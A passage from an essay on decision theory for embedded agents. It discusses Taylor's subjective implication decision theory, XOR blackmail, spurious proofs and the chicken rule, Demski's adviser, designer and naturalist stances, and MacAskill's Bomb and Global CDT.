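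Once the agent has seen heads, its beliefs imply that paying costs $10 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. If it had to choose before the toss, paying would be worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $10 = $499,995, and it would decide to pay. The agent therefore disagrees with its earlier self. Taylor suspected that the remedy is to stop assuming that an agent is a single thing with one continuous series of observations and actions, but didn't develop the idea. A participant in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* attributes the same failure in timeless decision theory to updating on the coin. On that account, the failure doesn't come from starting with the agent's point of view, since an agent could start there and still choose its policy before the toss.

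XOR blackmail is a harder case for the theory. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor investigates and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner won't pay. An owner who receives the letter can infer that paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are. Taylor confirmed to a reader that an agent following subjective implication decision theory pays.

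Paying doesn't get rid of any termites, though. Suppose one house in a hundred has them. Owners then lose an average of $10,000 to termites, whether or not they would pay the blackmailer. Those who would pay lose another $990 on average, because they get the letter whenever their house is sound.

| Problem | Subjective implication | EDT | CDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
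| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| XOR blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

### Is it just EDT?

Taylor at first listed EDT among the theories whose answers differ from this one's. A reader couldn't find a problem where the two differed and asked about XOR blackmail. Taylor then agreed that the theory was quite similar to EDT and corrected the text. Taylor was also no longer sure how EDT differs from timeless decision theory, except that EDT may have trouble when an agent is certain of its own action.

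It isn't much of a criticism of an agent to say that it agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem. David Lewis accused EDT of managing the news, and said it "commends the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it, because other theories, including functional decision theory, also recommend taking one box. XOR blackmail is a better test, and in that problem Taylor's agent pays $1,000 for good news about its house.

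The difficulty seems to come from how the account defines causes. "If I strike this match, it lights" counts as causal because the agent could refute it by striking the match. But an owner who has received the letter could also refute "if I pay, I will find no termites" by paying and then inspecting the house. Both statements pass the test, so the account provides no obvious way to distinguish striking the match, which causes it to light, from paying, which has no effect on the termites.

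Taylor saw a different advantage over timeless decision theory. Under that theory, the agent has to imagine intervening on a logical fact, the output of its computation, and nobody has explained what such an intervention would be. Taylor's agent, which isn't identical to any computation, believes that its actions match those of a machine. It works out what follows from that belief, so it never has to imagine a world in which mathematics is different.

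### The view from outside

Several readers thought Taylor's starting point was mistaken. One wrote that a world with perfect predictors contains no free choice, so an agent can only sensibly ask what its program will make it do. Taylor disagreed about cases where the agent can't observe the predictions. C can't block the agent at the time of the decision. The agent never tries to take the $10 and finds that C is taking the $5, because that mismatch would refute the claim that the agent runs on C.

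Another reader replied that this leaves only an illusion of freedom, because an outside predictor can know what the agent will do and the outside view overrides the inside one. In the reader's analogy, a person who feels like a million dollars but doesn't have the money isn't a millionaire. Taylor compared the two views to reference frames in physics, where two observers can assign different speeds to the same object without either being wrong, and argued that every supposedly outside view is the view of someone at another time and place. Before writing a post, Taylor can correctly believe that nothing has yet settled whether it will appear, and can correctly believe afterwards that the matter has been settled.

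The critic rejected the comparison. Determinism is a claim about the whole universe, and if it is true, the earlier belief was false when Taylor held it. Physics makes speed relative to an observer, but it doesn't make everything relative. The speed of light, for example, is the same for every observer. Taylor replied that the critic hadn't found a contradiction in the account, and the critic answered that a consistent theory can still be false.

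The critic also called the view relativism, and argued that a relativist can escape any contradiction by saying that a claim holds from one standpoint and its denial from another. Taylor answered that truth from a standpoint still obeys logic, so a claim can't be both true and untrue relative to the same observer. The critic thought a relativist could always escape the contradiction by adding a further qualification.

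The critic has the better argument about determinism, because an agent's inability to know its future action doesn't show that the action is open. But an agent can deliberate as long as it can't rule out taking either bill, and a determinist can accept that. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor puts the view in these more modest terms, as counterfactual nonrealism. Taylor admits there that it leads to "a sort of relativism", and for a time preferred policy-dependent source code for that reason.

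Drescher shows that the outside view doesn't have to eliminate choice. He calls a deterministic system a "choice machine" if we can sensibly ask what goal an action served, and whether a different action would have served it better. Jenann Ismael, in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, likewise argues that a better understanding of causal talk removes determinism's apparent threat to free will. Taylor doesn't expect to disagree with Drescher about the result of any experiment, but they disagree about whether to explain agency in terms of physics or the other way around.

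### The spurious proof returns

After finishing the account of subjective implication decision theory, Taylor added that the theory is very similar to proof-based UDT and by default has the same problem with spurious proofs. An agent that becomes sure it will take the $5 may take it for that reason.

This is possible even though, as Taylor points out, an agent can't finish simulating C before it acts. A proof about C doesn't have to follow C step by step. The argument from Löb's theorem doesn't, and the agent can find it in time if it knows C's program and searches for long enough.

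By Taylor's standard, "If I take the $10, I get nothing" isn't a law, since the agent could refute it by taking the $10. "I will take the $5" isn't a law either. This seems to be a reason to reject the spurious conditional, but the decision theory depends only on what the agent's beliefs imply, and a proof about C's program is as good a source of beliefs as any other. Once the agent has proved that C takes the $5, and believes that its own action matches C's, it is committed to predicting that it will take the $5, a prediction it was supposed to be able to refute at will. To keep such predictions out of its reasoning, it would have to distinguish what holds whatever it does from what holds only because of what it will do, which is hard for an embedded agent.

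So an account can use only terms the agent would recognise, such as "I", "my action" and "what I will observe", and still contain the formal fault of the five-and-ten program. Other theories that start from the agent's own beliefs may face the same risk. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and ben_levinstein, 2025) requires a theory to represent everything the agent can entertain, including self-referential propositions, and to exclude events the agent considers impossible. Both requirements suit an agent that reasons about itself. But they also let the agent think about its own choice, and once it is certain that it won't take the $10, it can no longer evaluate that option.

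Taylor's note suggests the chicken rule as a remedy. The rule fits the account unusually well because Taylor began with an agent that can falsify any prediction of its own action. Subjective implication decision theory never requires the agent to use this ability, so a proof that it will take the $5 can stand. The chicken rule would require the agent to act against such a proof.

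## Is decision theory advice to the agent or a specification for its designer?

The chicken rule is easier to justify to the programmer who writes it than to the agent that follows it. The programmer can trust that the rule will never be triggered, but an agent that had to obey it would take a bill for a reason unrelated to money. Decision theorists don't always make clear whether they are addressing the programmer or the agent, which may explain some of their longest disagreements.

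### A hole in the shape of an agent

Most people can easily say what would follow from taking each bill. Demski and Garrabrant think this is easy because we look at the problem from outside. We describe a table with two bills on it and leave the agent unspecified. We can then insert a program as the agent, see what it gets, and replace it with another, so for us the payoff is a function of the agent. But we can do this only because we have already divided the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", which Demski and Garrabrant call most of the work.

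The agent can't do the same from inside, because its world already contains it and it can't take itself out and watch another agent try. Demski and Garrabrant don't think the puzzle goes away if there are no correct counterfactuals and agents just make them up. Intelligent agents would still be doing something when they make decisions, and we would have to explain what it is.

Demski put the point another way in a forum discussion with Chris Leong, who had proposed erasing some of what an agent knows about itself. Leong starts with a complete description of a universe, including the agent, and asks how an outside judge could tell whether the agent decided well. Demski starts with a universe in which the agent's place is empty, and the theorist has to fill it with a program that will know its own source code. The theorist can compare many candidate programs, but once a program is in place,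 the universe it has to reason about is already complete.

Demski therefore treats the five-and-ten problem as a task for the theorist, who has to write a program that takes the $10 by a method that also works on other problems. Agents with the chicken rule do this, and they needn't see the problem as a puzzle about inconsistent actions. Leong replied that such an agent still implicitly reasons about inconsistent actions, and that we need to know whether it reasons well, especially in cases like Troll Bridge. They agreed that they mostly differed about what to study first. But Demski still worried that Leong's approach wasn't embedded enough, because the theorist is also part of the world and can't count on having a complete description of it.

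Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring tried to define intelligence for an embedded agent. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, the definition relies on a sort of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and chooses an agent to place in it. Real agents can't step outside the universe to work out how to think.

### Adviser, designer and naturalist

In a later essay, Demski distinguishes three stances a decision theorist can take. Under the advice stance, someone faces a choice, and the best theory gives the best advice in the widest range of cases. Under the design stance, the theorist builds decision procedures and sees how well they perform. Under the naturalist stance, the theorist observes that the world contains agents and tries to understand what they are, much as a psychologist would but more abstractly.

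José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* also gives decision theory three roles, one of which is to guide action, and argues that no single theory can fill them all. Bermúdez then concludes that no theory can fill any of them, because the roles can't be separated. A reviewer found that last step less convincing.

The adviser and the designer need different descriptions of a problem. An adviser needs what Demski calls a decision-point, which consists of the agent's beliefs and desires at one moment and the actions open to it. A designer needs a decision problem, which Demski defines as a process that takes in a decision procedure and produces a world, possibly with some help from chance. Along the way, the process can present the procedure with decision-points and use the actions that come back. Some of these may be hypothetical, as when a predictor works out what the agent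 would do in a case that never arises. The process can't read the procedure's source code.

A decision problem in this sense has a hole for the agent. A decision-point has none, because the agent is already there.

### The empty box

Transparent versions of Newcomb's problem separate the two stances. In Drescher's version, the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box. Suppose the predictor instead considers what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty. The small box always contains $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if the agent would leave the small box behind even with the large one empty. The agent now sees that the large box is empty.

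An adviser starts from the choice the agent now faces, which is to take the small box and get $1,000 or leave it and get nothing. CDT and EDT both recommend taking it, and so would almost anyone.

A designer has to choose a policy before the predictor acts. With a perfect predictor, the possible policies lead to these results:

| If the large box is empty | If the large box is full | What the agent sees | What it gets |
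|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take both | Full | $1,001,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take only the large box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take the small box | Either | Empty | $1,000 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 when the large box is empty and to take everything when it is full. An agent with this policy never sees an empty box, so it never has to give up the $1,000. UDT recommends this policy because it ranks policies by how good they look in advance.

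Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and every agent takes both boxes when the large one is full. An agent that would leave the small box when the large one is empty has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990, compared with 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 for an agent that would take it. The designer's policy is still far better, but one in a hundred of the agents that follow it will find the large box empty and leave the $1,000 behind.

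Suppose you are that agent. The predictor has finished, and your choice can't fill the box. You may agree that your policy was a good one to have, but the $990,990 is an average over agents that mostly aren't in your position, and leaving the $1,000 won't get you a share of it. By the working test, the policy relies only on what you know and both options are open to you, but it gives you no obvious reason to prefer nothing to $1,000. With a perfect predictor, the designer's defence is even stranger, because it amounts to saying that you are not in this situation at all.

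### Which agents can be in the problem?

Demski takes that defence seriously, because we shouldn't blame a decision procedure for what it would do in a situation it can't be in. The standard example is Smoking Lesion. A genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, and once we know whether someone has the lesion, their smoking is no further evidence about cancer. The agent prefers to smoke, whether or not it gets cancer. A CDT agent smokes, but an EDT agent is usually thought to abstain, for the same reason that it won't pet the kitten in the parasite example.

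Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of those with it smoke but only 10% of those without it do. Then 90% of smokers have the lesion. If everyone in this population followed CDT, they would all smoke, and only 50% of smokers would have the lesion. An agent that knows it follows CDT must therefore conclude that the original statistics are wrong or don't apply to it, so we would have to misinform it to put it in the problem as described.

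Demski calls a problem calibrated for a decision procedure if the beliefs the problem gives the procedure match what happens when the procedure is in place. In the main version, each decision point comes with an observation, and the agent's probabilities must equal the real probabilities given that observation. This requirement doesn't apply to observations that have no chance of occurring.

Smoking Lesion isn't calibrated for CDT, because the agent believes 90% of smokers have the lesion when only 50% do. Transparent Newcomb is calibrated whatever the agent's policy. An agent that would take the small box sees an empty large box and correctly believes it is empty. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would leave the small box never sees an empty large one, so the exemption applies. An adviser who looks only at decision-points can't see this difference between the puzzles, because the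 agent's beliefs are consistent in both.

Strict calibration causes trouble for EDT because the agent has to give probability 0 to any action it won't take. Demski considers several repairs. The agent could refuse every action that has probability 0, but then whoever sets its beliefs can make it take any action by giving all the others probability 0. It could instead take every action with some tiny probability, as an exploring agent does. If that probability doesn't depend on the lesion, smoking is no longer evidence of having it, so the EDT agent smokes too. Another repair is to require calibration for everything except the agent's own actions.

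David Lewis resisted restrictions of this kind. He granted that a fully rational agent, one that knows itself, would never face such a problem, but thought we could still ask what a partly rational agent should do. This is a natural question for an adviser, whose clients may not know themselves well. Demski answers that a designer doesn't introduce flaws on purpose, but admits that calibration is often unrealistic, since agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances and learning doesn't always correct their mistakes. Demski treats calibration as a stand-in for a fuller theory of how an agent learns about its own behaviour.

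The designer's standard also needs a prior, meaning the probabilities the agent assigns before it observes anything. CDT and EDT need only the agent's beliefs when it decides, but UDT has to judge policies by a prior that the decision problem doesn't supply. It's unclear what an embedded agent's prior should contain, including which mathematical facts the agent should already know.

### Making the bad case impossible

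Nate Soares summed up the designer's attitude as "decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent". An agent can do well by being the kind that never gets into a bad situation, as well as by making the best of the one it is in.

Demski gives the example of a predictor who cooks you dinner and serves only dishes you will eat. You dislike pudding, but if the predictor serves it, you can infer that you will eat it. An agent that reasons no further eats the pudding, but the predictor never serves pudding to an agent that would refuse it despite this inference.

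Leong thought the slogan could be true only by analogy, because a situation you are in must be consistent whatever you do. Leong prefers to talk about how a program responds to an input that represents a situation, since a program's response can ensure that it never receives that input in the real situation. Demski replied that the trigger needn't be an input, because an agent can predict its own action by reasoning, as in the chicken rule. They seem to agree about which programs do well. But Leong's wording suits someone examining a program from outside, who can ask how it would respond to an input it will never receive. An agent that finds itself in the situation can't so easily treat it as hypothetical.

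Demski and Garrabrant note that a predictor can also influence an agent by telling it the prediction. If the agent would do whatever the predictor said it would do, the predictor can control it by choosing what to say. The agent's protection is that it chooses how it would respond to each possible prediction. A designer can choose all of these responses in advance, whereas the agent may not think about them until it has heard the prediction.

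William MacAskill's example Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), illustrates a drawback of this approach. The paper is about functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that tells an agent to consider what would happen if the algorithm it runs had a different output. In the example, you must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted you would take Right. It left a note telling you that it had predicted this. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and you will never meet another agent or predictor.

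An FDT agent takes Left. Judged in advance, this policy almost always saves $100 and has a 10⁻²⁴ probability of causing a horrible death, so it is worth adopting unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. But when the agent chooses, it can see the bomb and knows that taking Left will kill it. Taking Left therefore violates MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that is certain of each action's outcome to take the action with the best one. The agent that leaves $1,000 beside an empty box also violates this principle.

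In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that the right answer depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, your response to a bomb didn't affect the prediction. In that case, a bomb in Left means the predictor made a mistake, and a UDT agent takes Right. The difficult case is when the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

Demski replied to MacAskill that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying clearly how agents come to face it. For Bomb, this has to include the cases in which Left is empty, and taking Left does best once we count those. MacAskill had objected to judging choices by a prior in this way. In his example, you expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then you taste both and prefer hummus. The prior favours avocado, but you should obviously eat hummus. Demski answered that the best policy according to the prior is to eat whichever you turn out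 to like.

This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb. Someone who has tasted both sandwiches would choose hummus, as would someone who planned ahead, but the person looking at the bomb has strong reason to reject the plan.

### One question or two?

MacAskill thinks the two sides are answering different questions. A criterion of rightness is the standard for judging an act, while a decision procedure is what someone follows when choosing. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would do worse than one who followed rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness. MacAskill reads FDT as mainly an account of which decision procedure is best to run, so he finds it odd to treat the three as rivals.

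MacAskill's alternative is Global CDT, which applies the causal standard to anything we might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is then usually the right act, but it may still be best to be a cooperative person, for example because other people can tell what you are like. MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure, because in a world that burned FDT agents at the stake you would hope your child followed another theory, and because no human brain could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment.

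Daniel Herrmann holds a similar view, according to Demski, who has discussed it with him. On this view, UDT gives different answers from EDT because it applies EDT's standard to policies instead of acts. Herrmann and colleagues favour a framework that doesn't require agents to rank acts they consider impossible, and that treats many apparent counterfactuals as claims about what an agent might learn later. One reader asked whether such an agent would get at most $1,000 the first time it faced Transparent Newcomb, and then change how it decides to do better in future.

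Cole Wyeth's *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* divides the subject into three levels. Action theory, which includes CDT, separates the decision-maker from the rest of the universe and looks for the best act. Policy theory looks for the best policy when other agents may know something about it. Agent theory, which includes embedded agency, looks for the best thing to build inside our universe. That thing might not be intelligent. If a flood is coming, it might be a boat. Wyeth thinks action theory is usually the most useful level for people, who can't rewrite their own brains.

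Wyeth also asks why the environment should be able to see an agent's policy but not its program. The same question applies to Demski's definition of a decision problem, which lets the environment query a procedure but not read its code. This restriction excludes a world that burns agents for following FDT. It makes comparisons between procedures fairer, but an embedded agent's environment may be able to read its code.

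Demski rejects a division into two questions mainly because of the naturalist stance. An agent in the wild has many parts that mostly serve common purposes, as when a shark's skin helps it glide through the water or an animal's heart pumps the blood it needs to look for food. An agent's decisions should fit together in the same way, so good advice shouldn't set them against one another. Global CDT appears to do so. Before the predictor acts, it favours being an agent that would leave the small box, but once the agent faces the empty box, it favours taking the small one. The earlier agent would pay to restrain the later one if it could.

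One way to make Demski's principle precise is to say that a conflict exists when another policy would be better from at least one decision-point and no worse from any other. This test doesn't settle the case of the empty box. When the predictor is fallible, an agent that finds the large box empty and wants only the money it can actually get loses $1,000 by leaving the small box, so the designer's policy is worse from that decision-point.

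Demski suggests, more tentatively, that an agent's decision-points may share uncertainty about what matters. How a coin landed could then be part of what the agent cares about. Such an agent could refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without its decisions conflicting, because it wants money in the real world and not in one where the coin landed differently. Demski hasn't worked out the details. If the suggestion is right, unity of purpose doesn't require the agent at the empty box to leave the $1,000 unless it still cares about the cases in which the box was full.

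### What could the agent tell itself?

The agent at the empty box might doubt that it is real. If the predictor works by simulation, the agent may be the simulated one, whose choice determines whether the real box gets the million. If it thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, leaving the small box costs it $500 on average and brings its real counterpart an average of $500,000. Demski considers a second kind of calibration that requires such doubt, because the predictor may imagine only agents that know they might be imaginary. The agent can then take its observations fully into account and still leave the $1,000.

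For this reason, Wyeth would take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and would take both if certain of not being in a simulation. But a predictor that reads the agent's brain directly may not need to simulate anyone. Dai points out that the agent also has to care about its counterpart, because a selfish simulation stops existing as soon as it has chosen and so has nothing to gain. Dai thinks people may well have such selfish values, and that UDT can't represent them.

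Another possible reason is loyalty to one's past self. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* illustrates this with a traveller dying in the desert. A driver who predicts people almost perfectly will rescue the traveller only if the traveller is going to pay $1,000 on reaching the city. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but would have been glad to commit to it beforehand. The post recommends committing now to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. It treats this commitment as a supplement to decision theory that leads to the same choices as FDT.

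The post then imagines someone who has made this commitment and faces the bomb. The person panics, weeps, reaches for the safe box but can't take it, and chooses the bomb because refusing it would betray their past self. Readers may find this easier to understand than an argument about algorithms, but it adds loyalty as a reason separate from the payoffs, and an agent that cares only about money doesn't have that reason.

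In counterfactual mugging, a builder who will receive the agent's winnings should want it to pay, because before the toss a policy of paying has the higher expected payoff. It is harder to imagine what the agent is thinking when it pays after seeing that it lost the toss. McAllister, who described UDT in two steps, also proposed a way to imagine the agent's motives without changing its calculations.

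The agent might regard every possible world as equally real and be pleased about the prize it wins in another one. Or it might think that only one world is actual but still care about the others. McAllister prefers to imagine an agent that cares only about the actual world, and in that world only about whether its present act maximises a fixed function that its builder gave it. The function still contains the builder's original probabilities, but they no longer express what the agent believes. McAllister compares the agent to a deontologist, who judges an act by whether it is right and not by its consequences. The agent is content after it pays because it has done the right thing.

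On this reading, the predictor can take the agent's money but nothing the agent values. One commenter objected that a decision-making algorithm can't care about the actual world, because it can care only about what is accessible in its mind. McAllister offered the description as a way to imagine the agent, not as a claim about how UDT works. It also applies only to forms of UDT that give each possible world its own probability and value.

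McAllister's agent leaves the $1,000 when it faces the empty box, and it doesn't need to believe that it is a simulation or that it once made a promise. Its reason concerns its present act. But it would be just as satisfied with a function that rewarded alphabetical order, if the builder had given it one. Only the builder could explain why it has this function instead, and the explanation would refer to money that the agent isn't going to get.
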